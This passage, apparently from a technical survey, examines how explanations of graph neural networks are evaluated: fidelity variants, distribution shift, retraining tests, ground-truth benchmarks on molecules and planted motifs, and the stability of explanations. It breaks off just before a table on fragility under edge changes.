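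Papers use different signs and names for these metrics, so it's worth checking the formula before comparing scores. *GInX-Eval* uses absolute values, so a deletion that raises the probability counts as much as one that lowers it. It also reports one minus the retention fidelity as "faithfulness", so a high score is good. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Fidelity+ means starting from an empty input and adding the top-ranked parts, while Fidelity− means removing them one after another. A fast drop under that Fidelity− is a good sign, the opposite of the usual meaning. Kakkad and colleagues list two metrics closely related to the label form. The probability of sufficiency is the percentage of graphs whose prediction stays the same when only the explanation remains, and the probability of necessity is the percentage whose prediction changes when the explanation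 is removed.

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines both fidelities as the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. This score is 0.68 for molecule A and 0.39 for B. Comparisons between explainers are still fair only at equal sparsity, because an explanation that includes the whole graph can score well. Its retention fidelity is zero, which is ideal, and its deletion fidelity is usually high because nothing remains after the deletion.

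### Explainers that optimise their own test

GNNExplainer searches for a mask that preserves the prediction, and retention fidelity measures whether the selected subgraph preserves it. Similarly, the score from deleting a single edge is the deletion fidelity of an explanation that contains only that edge. A good result in such a test shows that the search worked, but not that the explanation is right.

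A thorough search can even make the problem worse. A molecule with 31 bonds has 169,911 subsets of five bonds. If the network happens to assign the right class to a few meaningless fragments among them, a thorough search will find those fragments, which a weaker search might have missed, and they will pass the test.

The circularity does no harm if the question is only which small set of edges changes the output most. Fidelity measures this directly, so the explainer with the best score is the best one for that purpose. The circularity is a problem when someone uses the score as evidence about how the network handled the intact graph. It also makes comparisons unfair to methods that optimise something other than fidelity. Di Mauro and colleagues found that the score also depends on whether the test and the explainer remove edges in the same way.

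### A molecule without half its bonds

Distribution shift also distorts fidelity scores. A molecule with half its bonds removed is no longer a molecule, so the prediction may change because the input is unlike the training data rather than because evidence was lost.

In MUTAG, the usual explanation for a mutagenic molecule is the nitro group, with its two edges. To compute its retention fidelity, the experimenter gives the network those two edges alone, after training it on molecules with about 30. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that low error on the test set only shows that a classifier is good on typical graphs. It says nothing about fragments. For one of their proofs, they assume that the chance of a correct answer falls with the distance d from the nearest typical graph:

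chance of a correct answer = ( 1 / (d + 1) )^δ

The distance is the number of edges that differ, and δ describes how fragile the network is. With δ = 0.1, the chance is 87% when three edges differ and 71% when 29 do. These numbers only illustrate the assumption, since nobody has measured δ for a real network.

Distribution shift can distort the scores in both directions. A correct explanation gets a bad retention fidelity if the bare fragment is so unlike the training graphs that the network's prediction changes. Removing a worthless explanation can also leave a graph odd enough to change the prediction, which gives that explanation a good deletion fidelity.

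*GInX-Eval* provides the clearest evidence for the second error. On MUTAG and an artificial dataset of houses and grids, it removed edges outside the known explanation first. The network's accuracy fell even though the known explanation was still intact. Once the network was fine-tuned on the reduced graphs, its accuracy no longer fell, so the removed edges had not been needed.

In *MixupExplainer*, Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023) measured the shift inside the network by computing the cosine similarity between a GCN's vector for a whole graph and its vector for the known explanation alone. The size of the shift varied across datasets. The average similarity was 0.78 on MUTAG, 0.58 on BA-2Motifs and 0.48 on BA-Community, but 0.96 on trees with attached cycles.

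*GInX-Eval* also reports that, on graphs made from images of handwritten digits, the known explanation got a poor faithfulness score, while its opposite, which marks all the remaining edges as important, scored best. This result is less damning than it looks, because the known explanation covers only about a quarter of the edges, so its opposite keeps about three quarters of the graph. Keeping more of a graph usually preserves the prediction better, with or without distribution shift.

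The underlying disagreement is about what a score should measure. The network's output on a two-bond fragment is part of its behavior, however strange the fragment. Zheng and colleagues instead define a good explanation by how much information it carries about the label across realistic graphs. Correcting for the shift makes sense when studying what the network relies on in ordinary molecules, but not when studying how it will behave on damaged inputs.

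### Retraining: ROAR and GInX-Eval

Researchers in image recognition met this problem first. The test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) comes from Hooker and colleagues, and works as follows:

1. An explainer ranks the pixels of every training and test image.
2. The experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels from all of them.
3. A new network trains on the altered training images.
4. If it does badly on the altered test images, the removed pixels carried information that the rest of the image can't replace.

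The new network has trained on thousands of images with holes, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the holes can reveal the answer. Suppose an explainer marks exactly the pixels that show a dog. Removing them leaves a dog-shaped hole, from which the new network can still recognise a dog. Accuracy stays high, which makes a perfect explainer look useless. ROAR also needs a new network for every explainer, and it tests that network rather than the one that needed explaining.

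*GInX-Eval* adapts the idea to graphs. It fine-tunes the existing GNN instead of training a new one from scratch. For each share t, from 10% to 90%, the experimenters remove the top-ranked t of the edges from all the graphs, fine-tune the GNN on the reduced training graphs, and test it on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is one minus the resulting accuracy, so a high score means that the removed edges were informative. A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether the most informative edges come first:

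EdgeRank = Σₜ (1 − t) · [ GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t) ]

with t running from 0 to 0.8. If accuracy falls by 0.3 when the first 10% of edges go and then stays level, EdgeRank is 0.3. If the same fall comes between 50% and 60%, it is only 0.15.

The procedure worked well on the houses and grids, where the right answer is known. Accuracy fell sharply when the experimenters removed 10% of the edges in the order given by the known explanation, and it didn't fall at all when they used the opposite order. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for every order, including a random one.

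Occlusion, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, PGExplainer and RCExplainer did no better than random rankings. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did about as well as both random rankings and the known explanations. Ordinary faithfulness gave the opposite order, with occlusion and the gradient methods ahead of GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer.

The comparison with random rankings also casts doubt on the test itself. On every dataset with a known explanation except Benzene, removing edges at random hurt accuracy about as much as removing the correct edges, so the test does little to distinguish explainers that fall between the two. *GInX-Eval* suggests that random removal quickly hits a few important edges, and that breaking one edge of a pattern is enough to destroy it. Redundancy is another likely reason. If a molecule contains two rings and either is enough to predict the label, an explainer that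 ranks one ring first leaves the other intact, while random removal damages both.

Fine-tuning can also hide important edges by letting the GNN learn to use evidence it previously ignored. The score then measures what a network could learn from the remaining edges. On MUTAG, removing half the edges at random lowered accuracy only to 85%. The paper reports the drop after removing 90% in the correct order as both 18 and 28 percentage points, so the size of that effect is unclear.

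Leaks can also occur on graphs if, for example, an explainer removes six edges from graphs of one class and twelve from the other, so that the size of the remaining graph reveals the class. Comparing 12 explainers at nine levels also takes 108 rounds of fine-tuning for each network and dataset. *GInX-Eval* therefore recommends the procedure for validating measures that need less computation, not for everyday use.

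### Removing a random portion: Robust Fidelity

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues proposed making the perturbations smaller without changing the network. To compute robust deletion fidelity, they delete each edge of the explanation with a probability of 10%. To compute robust retention fidelity, they keep the whole explanation and delete each edge outside it with a probability of 10%. They repeat this 50 times and average the change in the output.

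In a molecule with 30 bonds and a six-bond explanation, ordinary retention fidelity removes 24 bonds, while the robust version removes 2.4 on average. This keeps the perturbed molecule much closer to the original but weakens the signal. For example, if the explanation is a two-edge nitro group, 81% of the samples for robust deletion fidelity remove neither edge. Removing nothing would avoid distribution shift entirely, but the score would always be zero.

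To test the measures, Zheng and colleagues damaged known correct explanations to different degrees by removing some of their edges and adding wrong ones. They checked whether the scores got worse as the damage increased. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the amount of damage. The ideal correlation is −1 for deletion fidelity and +1 for retention fidelity.

| Network and dataset | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, robust | Retention, ordinary | Retention, robust |
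|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

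This is a large improvement over ordinary fidelity. With a GCN on MUTAG, ordinary fidelity was slightly more likely to pick the wrong explanation than the right one under retention, and it was nearly useless under deletion.

Zheng and colleagues, however, calculated each correlation with the share of added wrong edges held fixed, then averaged the results. The table therefore shows that the robust measures respond to missing correct edges, but not that they respond to added wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures, like the ordinary ones, don't account for the size of an explanation.

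With GIN on Tree-Grid, every version of fidelity ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, the network may not rely on the attached grids at all. The "known" explanation could then be wrong for this network, in which case a low fidelity score for it would be correct.

### Fine-tuning on random gaps: F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* combines small random removals with fine-tuning. The experimenter makes a copy of the network and fine-tunes it on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of the whole. The gaps don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak an explainer's choices, and one copy serves for all the explainers in a comparison. The test then removes random portions of the explanation, or of the rest, but never more than the copy has learned to handle. For an explanation of s parts in an input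 of n parts, the share removed is

α⁺ = min( α, βn / s )

where α is the share that the experimenter would otherwise remove. With n = 100, β = 0.1, s = 40 and α = 0.5, the test would have removed 20 parts. The limit is 10, so α⁺ is 0.25.

The main experiments cover images, time series and text, but not graphs. Zheng and colleagues took explanations from an established method, added increasing amounts of noise, and checked whether each measure ranked the noisier versions lower. The next table gives the rank correlations for the deletion tests on images, where −1 is perfect. "Random portions" is Robust Fidelity applied to images. The explanations came from SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM.

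| Images and explanations | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Random portions | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Removing random portions solves most of the problem on its own, and fine-tuning makes a difference in only one row of the table. In that row, ROAR almost always scored noisy explanations above the originals. These conclusions assume that the original explanations were good. If Grad-CAM's were not, adding noise would not necessarily make them worse.

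On text, the ordinary fidelity measure was close to perfect because the language models were robust to missing words. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first checking how fast a model's accuracy falls as random parts of the input are removed, and using ordinary fidelity if it barely falls. That check would be just as easy on graphs.

They also prove that, under strong assumptions, the score can show how large an explanation should be. Suppose 10 parts matter equally, the explainer ranks them first, and the test always removes five parts at random from the top s. At s = 10, all five removed parts are important. At s = 20, only half of them are on average, so the score drops, and its peak marks the true size. The proof requires a ranking by exact Shapley values and parts that fall into clear tiers of importance, which may be rare in practice.

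Fine-tuning on graphs can also introduce wrong labels. It keeps the original label when parts of a molecule are removed, but deleting a bond from a nitro group can remove what made the molecule mutagenic. The copy then learns to predict "mutagenic" from whatever remains. Its predictions become more stable, but it may no longer rely on the same evidence as the original network.

### Explainers that rebuild the graph

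The shift also misleads explainers during their own search, because they have to judge subgraphs by the network's output. *MixupExplainer* changes the search instead of the test. At each step it takes the current explanation, attaches the unimportant part of another randomly chosen graph, and runs the network on the result. In the simplest case, with both graphs on the same nodes, the edge mask of the mixture is

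M(mix) = M_a + (A_b − M_b)

where M_a is the mask for the graph in question, A_b is the other graph's adjacency matrix, and M_b is that graph's mask. Graphs usually have different nodes, so in practice the method puts the two side by side and joins them with a few random edges. The explainer then adjusts its masks so that the mixture gets the original prediction.

The table shows how well the learned masks picked out the known explanation, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

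| Explainer | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Grid | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| GNNExplainer with mixing | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| PGExplainer | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| PGExplainer with mixing | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Mixing helped most on BA-2Motifs. Some of the other gains mean less, because GNNExplainer's 32% improvement on Tree-Grid only raises it from worse than chance to chance, and PGExplainer's gain on MUTAG is well within the variation between runs. Mixing did bring the network's representations closer to those of the original graphs, with cosine similarity rising from 0.58 to 0.90 on BA-2Motifs and from 0.78 to 0.85 on MUTAG.

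Zhang and colleagues prove that mixing reduces the shift, but the proof assumes that the explainer has already found the right explanation and that the rest of a graph is independent of it. Early in the search, the supposedly unimportant part of the other molecule may well contain a nitro group, and the model would then predict "mutagenic" whatever the explanation contains. The mixture also isn't a realistic molecule, because it contains the atoms of both molecules, joined by random edges placed without regard to the rules of chemistry.

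ProxyExplainer, from *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024), replaces the borrowed part with a generated one, so that the network is given a complete "proxy" graph that resembles the data. Its scores for recovering known explanations range from 0.76 to 0.98 across six datasets. A generator avoids the random joins, but if it has learned that certain fragments usually occur together, it may put back the evidence that the explanation left out. An incomplete explanation would then look sufficient.

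### Measures that disagree

With so many versions of fidelity available, it matters whether they agree. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that they need not. They write the common measures in one form:

sufficiency = average change in the output when the explanation stays and the rest varies

necessity = average change in the output when the rest stays and the explanation varies

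The measures differ in how they quantify the change and which variations they allow. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, changing the set of allowed variations can move an explanation's score from one end of the scale to the other.

The differences were smaller in practice than in the proof. An experiment on an artificial dataset scored the explanations of three GNNs with two sets of variations. The first set deleted edges and also swapped in the rest of another graph, while the second only deleted edges. On familiar kinds of graph, the model LECI scored 81 and GSAT scored 78 with the first set, but LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84 with the second. The order changed, but the gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs. The proof is therefore the stronger argument, although it shows only that large disagreements are possible, not that they are common.

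Deletion fidelity can fail to penalize superfluous edges. In a one-layer GNN, if a long chain of nodes ends at node v, only the last edge can affect the prediction for v. An explanation that contains just this edge has the same deletion fidelity as one that contains the entire chain, because deleting either removes the only message v receives.

Robust Fidelity also fails to penalize irrelevant edges in an explanation. If an explanation contains two relevant edges and the test deletes each edge with a probability of 10%, it deletes at least one of the two in 19% of samples, however many irrelevant edges the explanation contains. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. With the same two relevant edges, a test that deletes one edge picks a relevant one half the time in an explanation of four edges, but only 10% of the time in an explanation of 20. When they enlarged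 GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of the graph to the top 90%, their measure fell from 54 to 34, while Robust deletion fidelity rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

Perfect faithfulness can provably be a poor goal. If a GNN gives different outputs for any two different neighbourhoods, as GIN can, every edge within reach affects the output a little. The only perfectly faithful explanation is then the whole computation graph, which is uninformative.

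### Explanations known to be false

A direct way to test a measure is to give it explanations known to be wrong. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, did this with self-explaining GNNs, in which one part of the network selects a subgraph as the explanation and another part predicts the class from it. They trained such networks to predict accurately while selecting subgraphs unrelated to the class. A good measure should reject nearly all of these explanations.

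Their own measure is the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). If an explanation R really is sufficient, the prediction should survive whatever happens to the rest of the graph. EST therefore looks for the worst case:

EST = largest change in the output over all graphs G′ that contain R and lie within G

There are too many such graphs to try them all, so the test samples 50. To make each one, it keeps the explanation, drops each node outside it with probability one half, and then drops each remaining edge outside it with the same probability.

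The next table shows the percentage of false explanations that each measure rejected, as a range across three network designs. "Swapping" replaces the rest of the graph with that of another graph. In RBGV, an artificial dataset, the class depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The digits are images turned into graphs, and the sentences are positive or negative film reviews.

| Measure | RBGV | Digits | MUTAG | Sentences |
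|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion fidelity | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Retention fidelity | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Robust retention fidelity | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swapping | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Deletion fidelity does so badly on MUTAG because these networks choose which subgraph to show using other parts of the molecule. The predicting part of the network responds to the subgraph it receives, so deleting that subgraph usually changes the prediction, and the explanation passes as necessary. This failure doesn't carry over directly to explainers such as GNNExplainer, which are separate from the network and can't influence its predictions.

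EST catches more mainly because it removes nodes as well as edges, in many combinations. Removing edges may not change the prediction of a network that counts blue and red nodes, which is why Robust retention fidelity detected almost nothing on RBGV. Ordinary retention fidelity does remove nodes, but it tries only one perturbation, removing everything outside the explanation, and the prediction can stay the same by chance. Taking the largest change also helps in everyday use, since an average would dilute a rare but revealing change. It doesn't explain EST's lead in the table, because Azzolin and colleagues rejected an explanation if a single perturbation changed the prediction, whichever sufficiency measure they were using.

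The comparison is a little unfair to Robust Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues, who proposed the measure, keep 90% of the edges outside the explanation, but Azzolin and colleagues describe removing 90% of them. The figures in the table may therefore not apply to the original measure.

EST still missed about half of the false explanations on RBGV, probably because random removal rarely reverses a clear majority. If a graph has 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, and the network counts correctly, dropping each node with a probability of one half removes the blue majority in about 3% of samples. The chance that at least one of 50 samples changes the prediction is then roughly three in four. With 70 blue nodes and 30 red ones, that chance is below 1%. More samples help. With one of the three designs, the share of false explanations that EST rejected rose to about 65% as the number of samples grew to 1,000.

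A measure could also score well in this table by rejecting everything. Azzolin and colleagues tested for this using explanations that contain all the relevant information. EST rejected 1% of them on RBGV and 1–7% on the digits, while swapping rejected 35–93%, so swapping's high scores in the table are weak evidence that it distinguishes good explanations from bad ones.

They did not run this check on molecules, where it would matter most. EST often removes most of a molecule, and it doesn't show whether a prediction changed because the network lost evidence or because the remaining fragment was unusual. Azzolin and colleagues accept that EST may reject some correct explanations, because they consider it worse to accept a false one. The 94–97% on MUTAG is therefore good evidence that EST is sensitive, but not that a molecular explanation it rejects is wrong.

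Azzolin and colleagues also found false explanations that nobody had planted when they trained the same designs in the normal way, with settings that favour small explanations. One network classified 87% of the digits correctly while highlighting background pixels. EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations and retention fidelity rejected 69%, with large differences between training runs.

EST tests only whether an explanation is sufficient, so unnecessary edges don't lower an explanation's score. On the sentences, one network with an accuracy of 84% returned the whole graph as its explanation every time. EST, retention fidelity and Robust retention fidelity all rejected 0% of these explanations. Only their sparsity, which is zero, shows that they are uninformative.

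## Tests against known answers and tests of stability

False explanations can score well on fidelity measures, so researchers often test explainers on tasks where they already know which edges or nodes should matter. But an explainer is supposed to describe the network, and a network can solve a task in a way nobody intended, so a correct explanation may not match the known answer. Funke and colleagues argue that the true explanation of a prediction would have to come from the trained network itself. Another common test is to change the graph slightly and check whether the explanation stays the same.

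### Where the known answer comes from

In planted-motif datasets such as BA-Shapes, the answer is the set of edges in the motif, such as the six edges of a house. In rule-labelled datasets, a program labels each molecule by its structure. If the label depends on whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, the ring is the answer. The answer is less reliable in Mutagenicity because the labels come from laboratory tests. Benchmarks treat NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the answer, but a molecule may cause mutations for other reasons.

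In all these cases, *BAGEL* (2022) warns, it may be unclear whether the network used the supposed answer.

### When the house is not the answer

Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested whether a network needs the whole house to classify a node in BA-Shapes. They gave a three-layer GCN various parts of the house around the node where the roof meets the left wall. The GCN nearly always predicted the right class from the whole house, but it also did so from the triangular roof alone and from the square alone. If the network needs only the triangle, an explainer that returns those three edges is right, but its recall is 50% because the official answer has all six edges of the house.

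Himmelhuber and colleagues propose searching for the motif that gives the most confident correct prediction and using that motif as the answer. But this risks the hindsight bias described earlier, because the network may use the whole house even if a triangle would be enough.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, whose earlier paper argued against occlusion on graphs, raise related problems in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021):

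- **Redundant answers.** Suppose a network predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected node. If two infected nodes are equally close, either path explains the prediction, but a benchmark that lists only one path marks the other as an error.
- **Weak networks.** A network that performs poorly may not have learned the intended rule at all, so there is no reason to expect the intended explanation.
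- **Trivial answers.** A simple rule that never consults the network may find the motif.

Their code includes three purpose-built benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation.

The evidence on weak networks is mixed. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) found that explanations were about as accurate for nodes their network misclassified as for nodes it classified correctly.

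The evidence for trivial answers is stronger. *GraphFramEx*, by Amara and colleagues, included personalised PageRank in its comparison. This method scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps restarting from the node being explained, so it mostly favours nearby nodes. It performed best on the synthetic benchmarks, although it does not use the network's weights. Gradient methods did better on tasks with more complex graph structure. The PageRank result fits the earlier one, in which gradients found the houses with 94% precision on a network that had learned practically nothing.

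One remedy is to make the answers larger and more varied. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduces a generator that controls the size of the planted patterns, among other properties. Eight explainers tested in that paper failed on graphs whose correct explanations were large.

### Scores that flatter the explainer

Even when the correct edges are known, the AUC, which many papers report, can be high when every edge at the top of the ranking is wrong. The average computation graph in BA-Shapes has about six correct edges and 1,100 wrong ones. On such a graph, an explainer that ranks 22 wrong edges above all six correct ones still has an AUC of 0.98, although its top six edges are all wrong.

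Himmelhuber and colleagues measured the effect on GNNExplainer. The next table includes the area under the precision–recall curve, a stricter score that drops quickly when wrong edges rank near the top. The last two columns give the share of correct edges among the top six and the top 20.

| Node explained | AUC | Precision–recall area | Recall, top 6 | Recall, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof of a house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
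| Shoulder | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Node in a cycle | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Experimenters usually choose six edges because they know that the motif has six, but a real user would not know this. Keeping only the top six edges can also fail to preserve the network's prediction. When the network received only GNNExplainer's top six edges, it predicted a different class for 66% of roof nodes. Across all of BA-Shapes, this happened for 19% of nodes with GNNExplainer and 18% with PGExplainer.

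### The Google benchmark of 2020

In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues built one of the first large tests of this kind. In the molecule tasks, models predicted whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, or a combination such as a fluoride and a carbonyl group. The models also predicted, in another task, a measure of solubility calculated atom by atom with a formula from chemistry. Three more were planted-motif tasks from Ying and colleagues.

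The design addresses two of the pitfalls. When a molecule contains the target group twice, highlighting either copy or both counts as correct. The combination tasks include equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only one, only the other, and neither, so a network that detects only fluoride is right on three quarters of the molecules. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues trained 195 configurations for each combination of network design, attribution method and task. They kept the best 10%, all with predictive performance above 95%, so those networks can't have relied on one group alone.

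The networks were GCN, GAT and two more general designs, MPNN and Graph Nets, which also use information on edges or the whole graph. None of the attribution methods deletes anything. Most use gradients, one reads GAT's attention weights, and one, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), splits up the final sum. If the network adds up the last node vectors hⱼ and multiplies the result by output weights w, node j contributes exactly

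score of node j = w · hⱼ

CAM did best overall, followed by Integrated Gradients, while attention weights did poorly. However, CAM works only if the network ends in a sum or average. GCN was the easiest network to explain, and the results for Graph Nets varied widely.

The baseline for Integrated Gradients was a "null graph" with the same connections but unspecified atoms and bonds. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues added null graphs with random labels to the training data so that the network would treat them as uninformative. This is a sensible solution to the filler problem, but only people who train the network themselves can use it.

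In the most informative experiment, the training data were designed to make networks learn the wrong rule. The labels depended on one chemical group, but a growing share of the training molecules with that group also contained another, until the networks responded to the pair. A good attribution method should then highlight both groups, even though only one determines the label. CAM and Integrated Gradients consistently did so. Unlike an ordinary known-answer test, this one checks whether an explanation matches what the network learned, even when that differs from the intended rule.

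### Eight molecule tasks in 2026

Luo and colleagues compared ten methods, including random scores and their own method, NICE. They trained GINs on eight molecule tasks, kept the 30% of edges that each method ranked highest, and averaged the results over five runs. Half of the tasks come from *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), by Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, who label drug-like molecules by structural rules, such as whether they contain an indole (a pair of fused rings).

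The table shows five of the tasks. Each cell gives the F1 score and then the recall, both as percentages.

| Method | Benzene | Alkane–Carbonyl | Mutagenicity | Indole | Rings-Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 30.8 / 32.7 | 8.9 / 33.9 | 20.1 / 39.5 | 29.5 / 29.9 | 41.2 / 30.0 |
| Plain gradients | 47.3 / 50.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 49.0 / 90.1 | 50.0 / 53.3 | 38.0 / 27.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 25.9 / 50.7 | 32.2 / 60.0 | 31.8 / 59.4 | 42.2 / 45.7 | 51.5 / 38.0 |
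| PGExplainer | 65.0 / 66.8 | 26.4 / 94.7 | 51.7 / 91.5 | 46.7 / 49.4 | 52.7 / 37.9 |
| NICE | 78.5 / 82.6 | 27.3 / 97.6 | 53.9 / 93.9 | 68.7 / 76.6 | 59.5 / 44.3 |

By F1, GNNExplainer is worse than random on benzene and the best of all ten methods on Alkane–Carbonyl. Both results are doubtful. For a single molecule,

F1 = 2c / (k + m) and recall = c / m

where k is the number of edges kept, m the number in the known answer, and c the number of correct edges among those kept. If every method keeps the same share of edges, k and m are the same for all of them, so a method that finds more correct edges scores higher on both measures. Averages over many molecules can differ a little, but not this much. On benzene, plain gradients and GNNExplainer have nearly the same recall, yet one F1 score is almost twice the other. On Alkane–Carbonyl, NICE finds nearly every correct edge and still has a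 lower F1 than GNNExplainer, which finds 60%. GNNExplainer's explanations may have had a different size, or the scores may cover different molecules. Its AUC is above random on benzene (62 against 52) and well below PGExplainer's on Alkane–Carbonyl (67 against 84).

Even without these two scores, the ranking of methods changes from task to task. Plain gradients found 90% of the correct edges on Mutagenicity, none on Alkane–Carbonyl, and slightly fewer than random scores did on Rings-Count. PGExplainer did much better than gradients on benzene but worse on indole.

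The fixed share of 30% also makes scores hard to compare between columns. In Rings-Count, the known answer covers about 61% of the edges, so even a perfect explainer would have a recall of about 49%, and NICE's 44% is close to that maximum. In Alkane–Carbonyl, the known answer is so small that a perfect explainer has to include many wrong edges, which keeps its F1 low.

Luo and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and their own method ranks first overall. The comparison also leaves out single-edge deletion, Shapley methods, and both winners of the 2020 benchmark.

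Proszewska and colleagues found that the explainers they tested consistently failed to highlight the relevant structures, even though their GIN scored an F1 above 92% on every task. A method's node scores could also contradict its edge scores. They describe the dataset as a unit test because its answers come from the labelling rule rather than from chemists. A network with a high classification score probably learned something close to the rule, but it may not have used the same atoms.

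Averages can hide these reversals. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) presents a benchmark that needs no known answers and averages its scores over explanations, networks and datasets. It covers eight explainers on ten tasks but leaves out PGExplainer, SubgraphX and others because they lack an explicit open-source licence.

### Disease genes and highly connected nodes

Biologists often want to know which genes a graph neural network relied on, and some genes interact with far more partners than others. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (May 2026), Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues tested four explainers on this kind of data: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer, and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards through the layers.

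The first tests used small artificial graphs of 8 to 12 nodes, with one number per node representing a gene's activity. The class depended on one of four signals: a single node, a hub and its neighbours, a connected group of five nodes, or a chain of five nodes with increasing activity. All four explainers usually found the single node, and plain gradients ranked it first every time. The next table shows the average share of attribution assigned to the correct nodes for the other signals.

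| Signal | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and neighbours | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Group of five | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Chain of five | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.77 |

An explainer that gave all 12 nodes equal scores would get 0.42 in the last two rows, so plain gradients and GNNExplainer barely improve on that.

However, the test favours the other two methods. In the hub graphs, the hub has a value of about 0.8 in either direction and its neighbours about 2. The remaining nodes contain only noise, typically around 0.24. Ranking nodes by the size of their values would find the signal without any network, and Integrated Gradients reproduces much of this ranking automatically because it multiplies by the value. The signal is also redundant. Each neighbour's value alone nearly always reveals the class, so a perfectly accurate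 network could ignore some of the neighbours, and an explainer that left those out would be right.

Higgins and colleagues trained a network on gene activity from 1,222 breast cancer samples, using a map of protein interactions as the graph. They examined the neighbourhoods of four well-known cancer genes: TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. Integrated Gradients gave these neighbourhoods scores 4 to 11 times the background level, compared with about 2 times for plain gradients, 1.6 to 2.9 times for LRP, and less than 0.3 times for GNNExplainer. For BRCA1, GNNExplainer's scores rose with distance from the gene.

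Integrated Gradients had the worst AUC for ranking neighbourhood genes above others, about 0.3. Most of those genes therefore ranked below a typical gene outside the neighbourhood, and a few very high scores produced the concentration. Plain gradients had the best AUC, about 0.6.

A gene's number of connections strongly affected its rank. When Higgins and colleagues scored every gene by how much attribution surrounds it, the ranking from Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of connections. After they corrected for connections, BRCA1 fell from rank 900 to 2,037. This may not be a fault in the explainer, because a network that adds up messages gives a well-connected gene many routes to the output. Such a gene may really influence the prediction more, whether or not it matters more in the disease.

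A weighted combination of Integrated Gradients and plain gradients moved TP53 to rank 5 and BRCA1 to rank 72, and the correction for connections hardly changed either rank. But Higgins and colleagues designed this score around a pattern they had seen in the same four genes, so its success on those genes is weak evidence. They treat the other genes it finds as hypotheses to test.

### Two changed edges

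Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also tested stability, using 1,600 slightly altered molecules that still contained the correct answer. On average, attribution accuracy didn't change for any method, and CAM varied least. Random scores would also pass this test, since their expected AUC is 0.5 both before and after the molecules are altered.

Carefully chosen changes have much larger effects. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, studied GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT (a network with built-in explanations) on six datasets. They changed two edges per graph without changing the predicted class or removing any edge in the original explanation. The table shows the share of the original explanation's edges that were missing from the new one, first after two random changes and then after the most damaging kind of change they tested. The last two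 rows use graphs altered to mislead other explainers.

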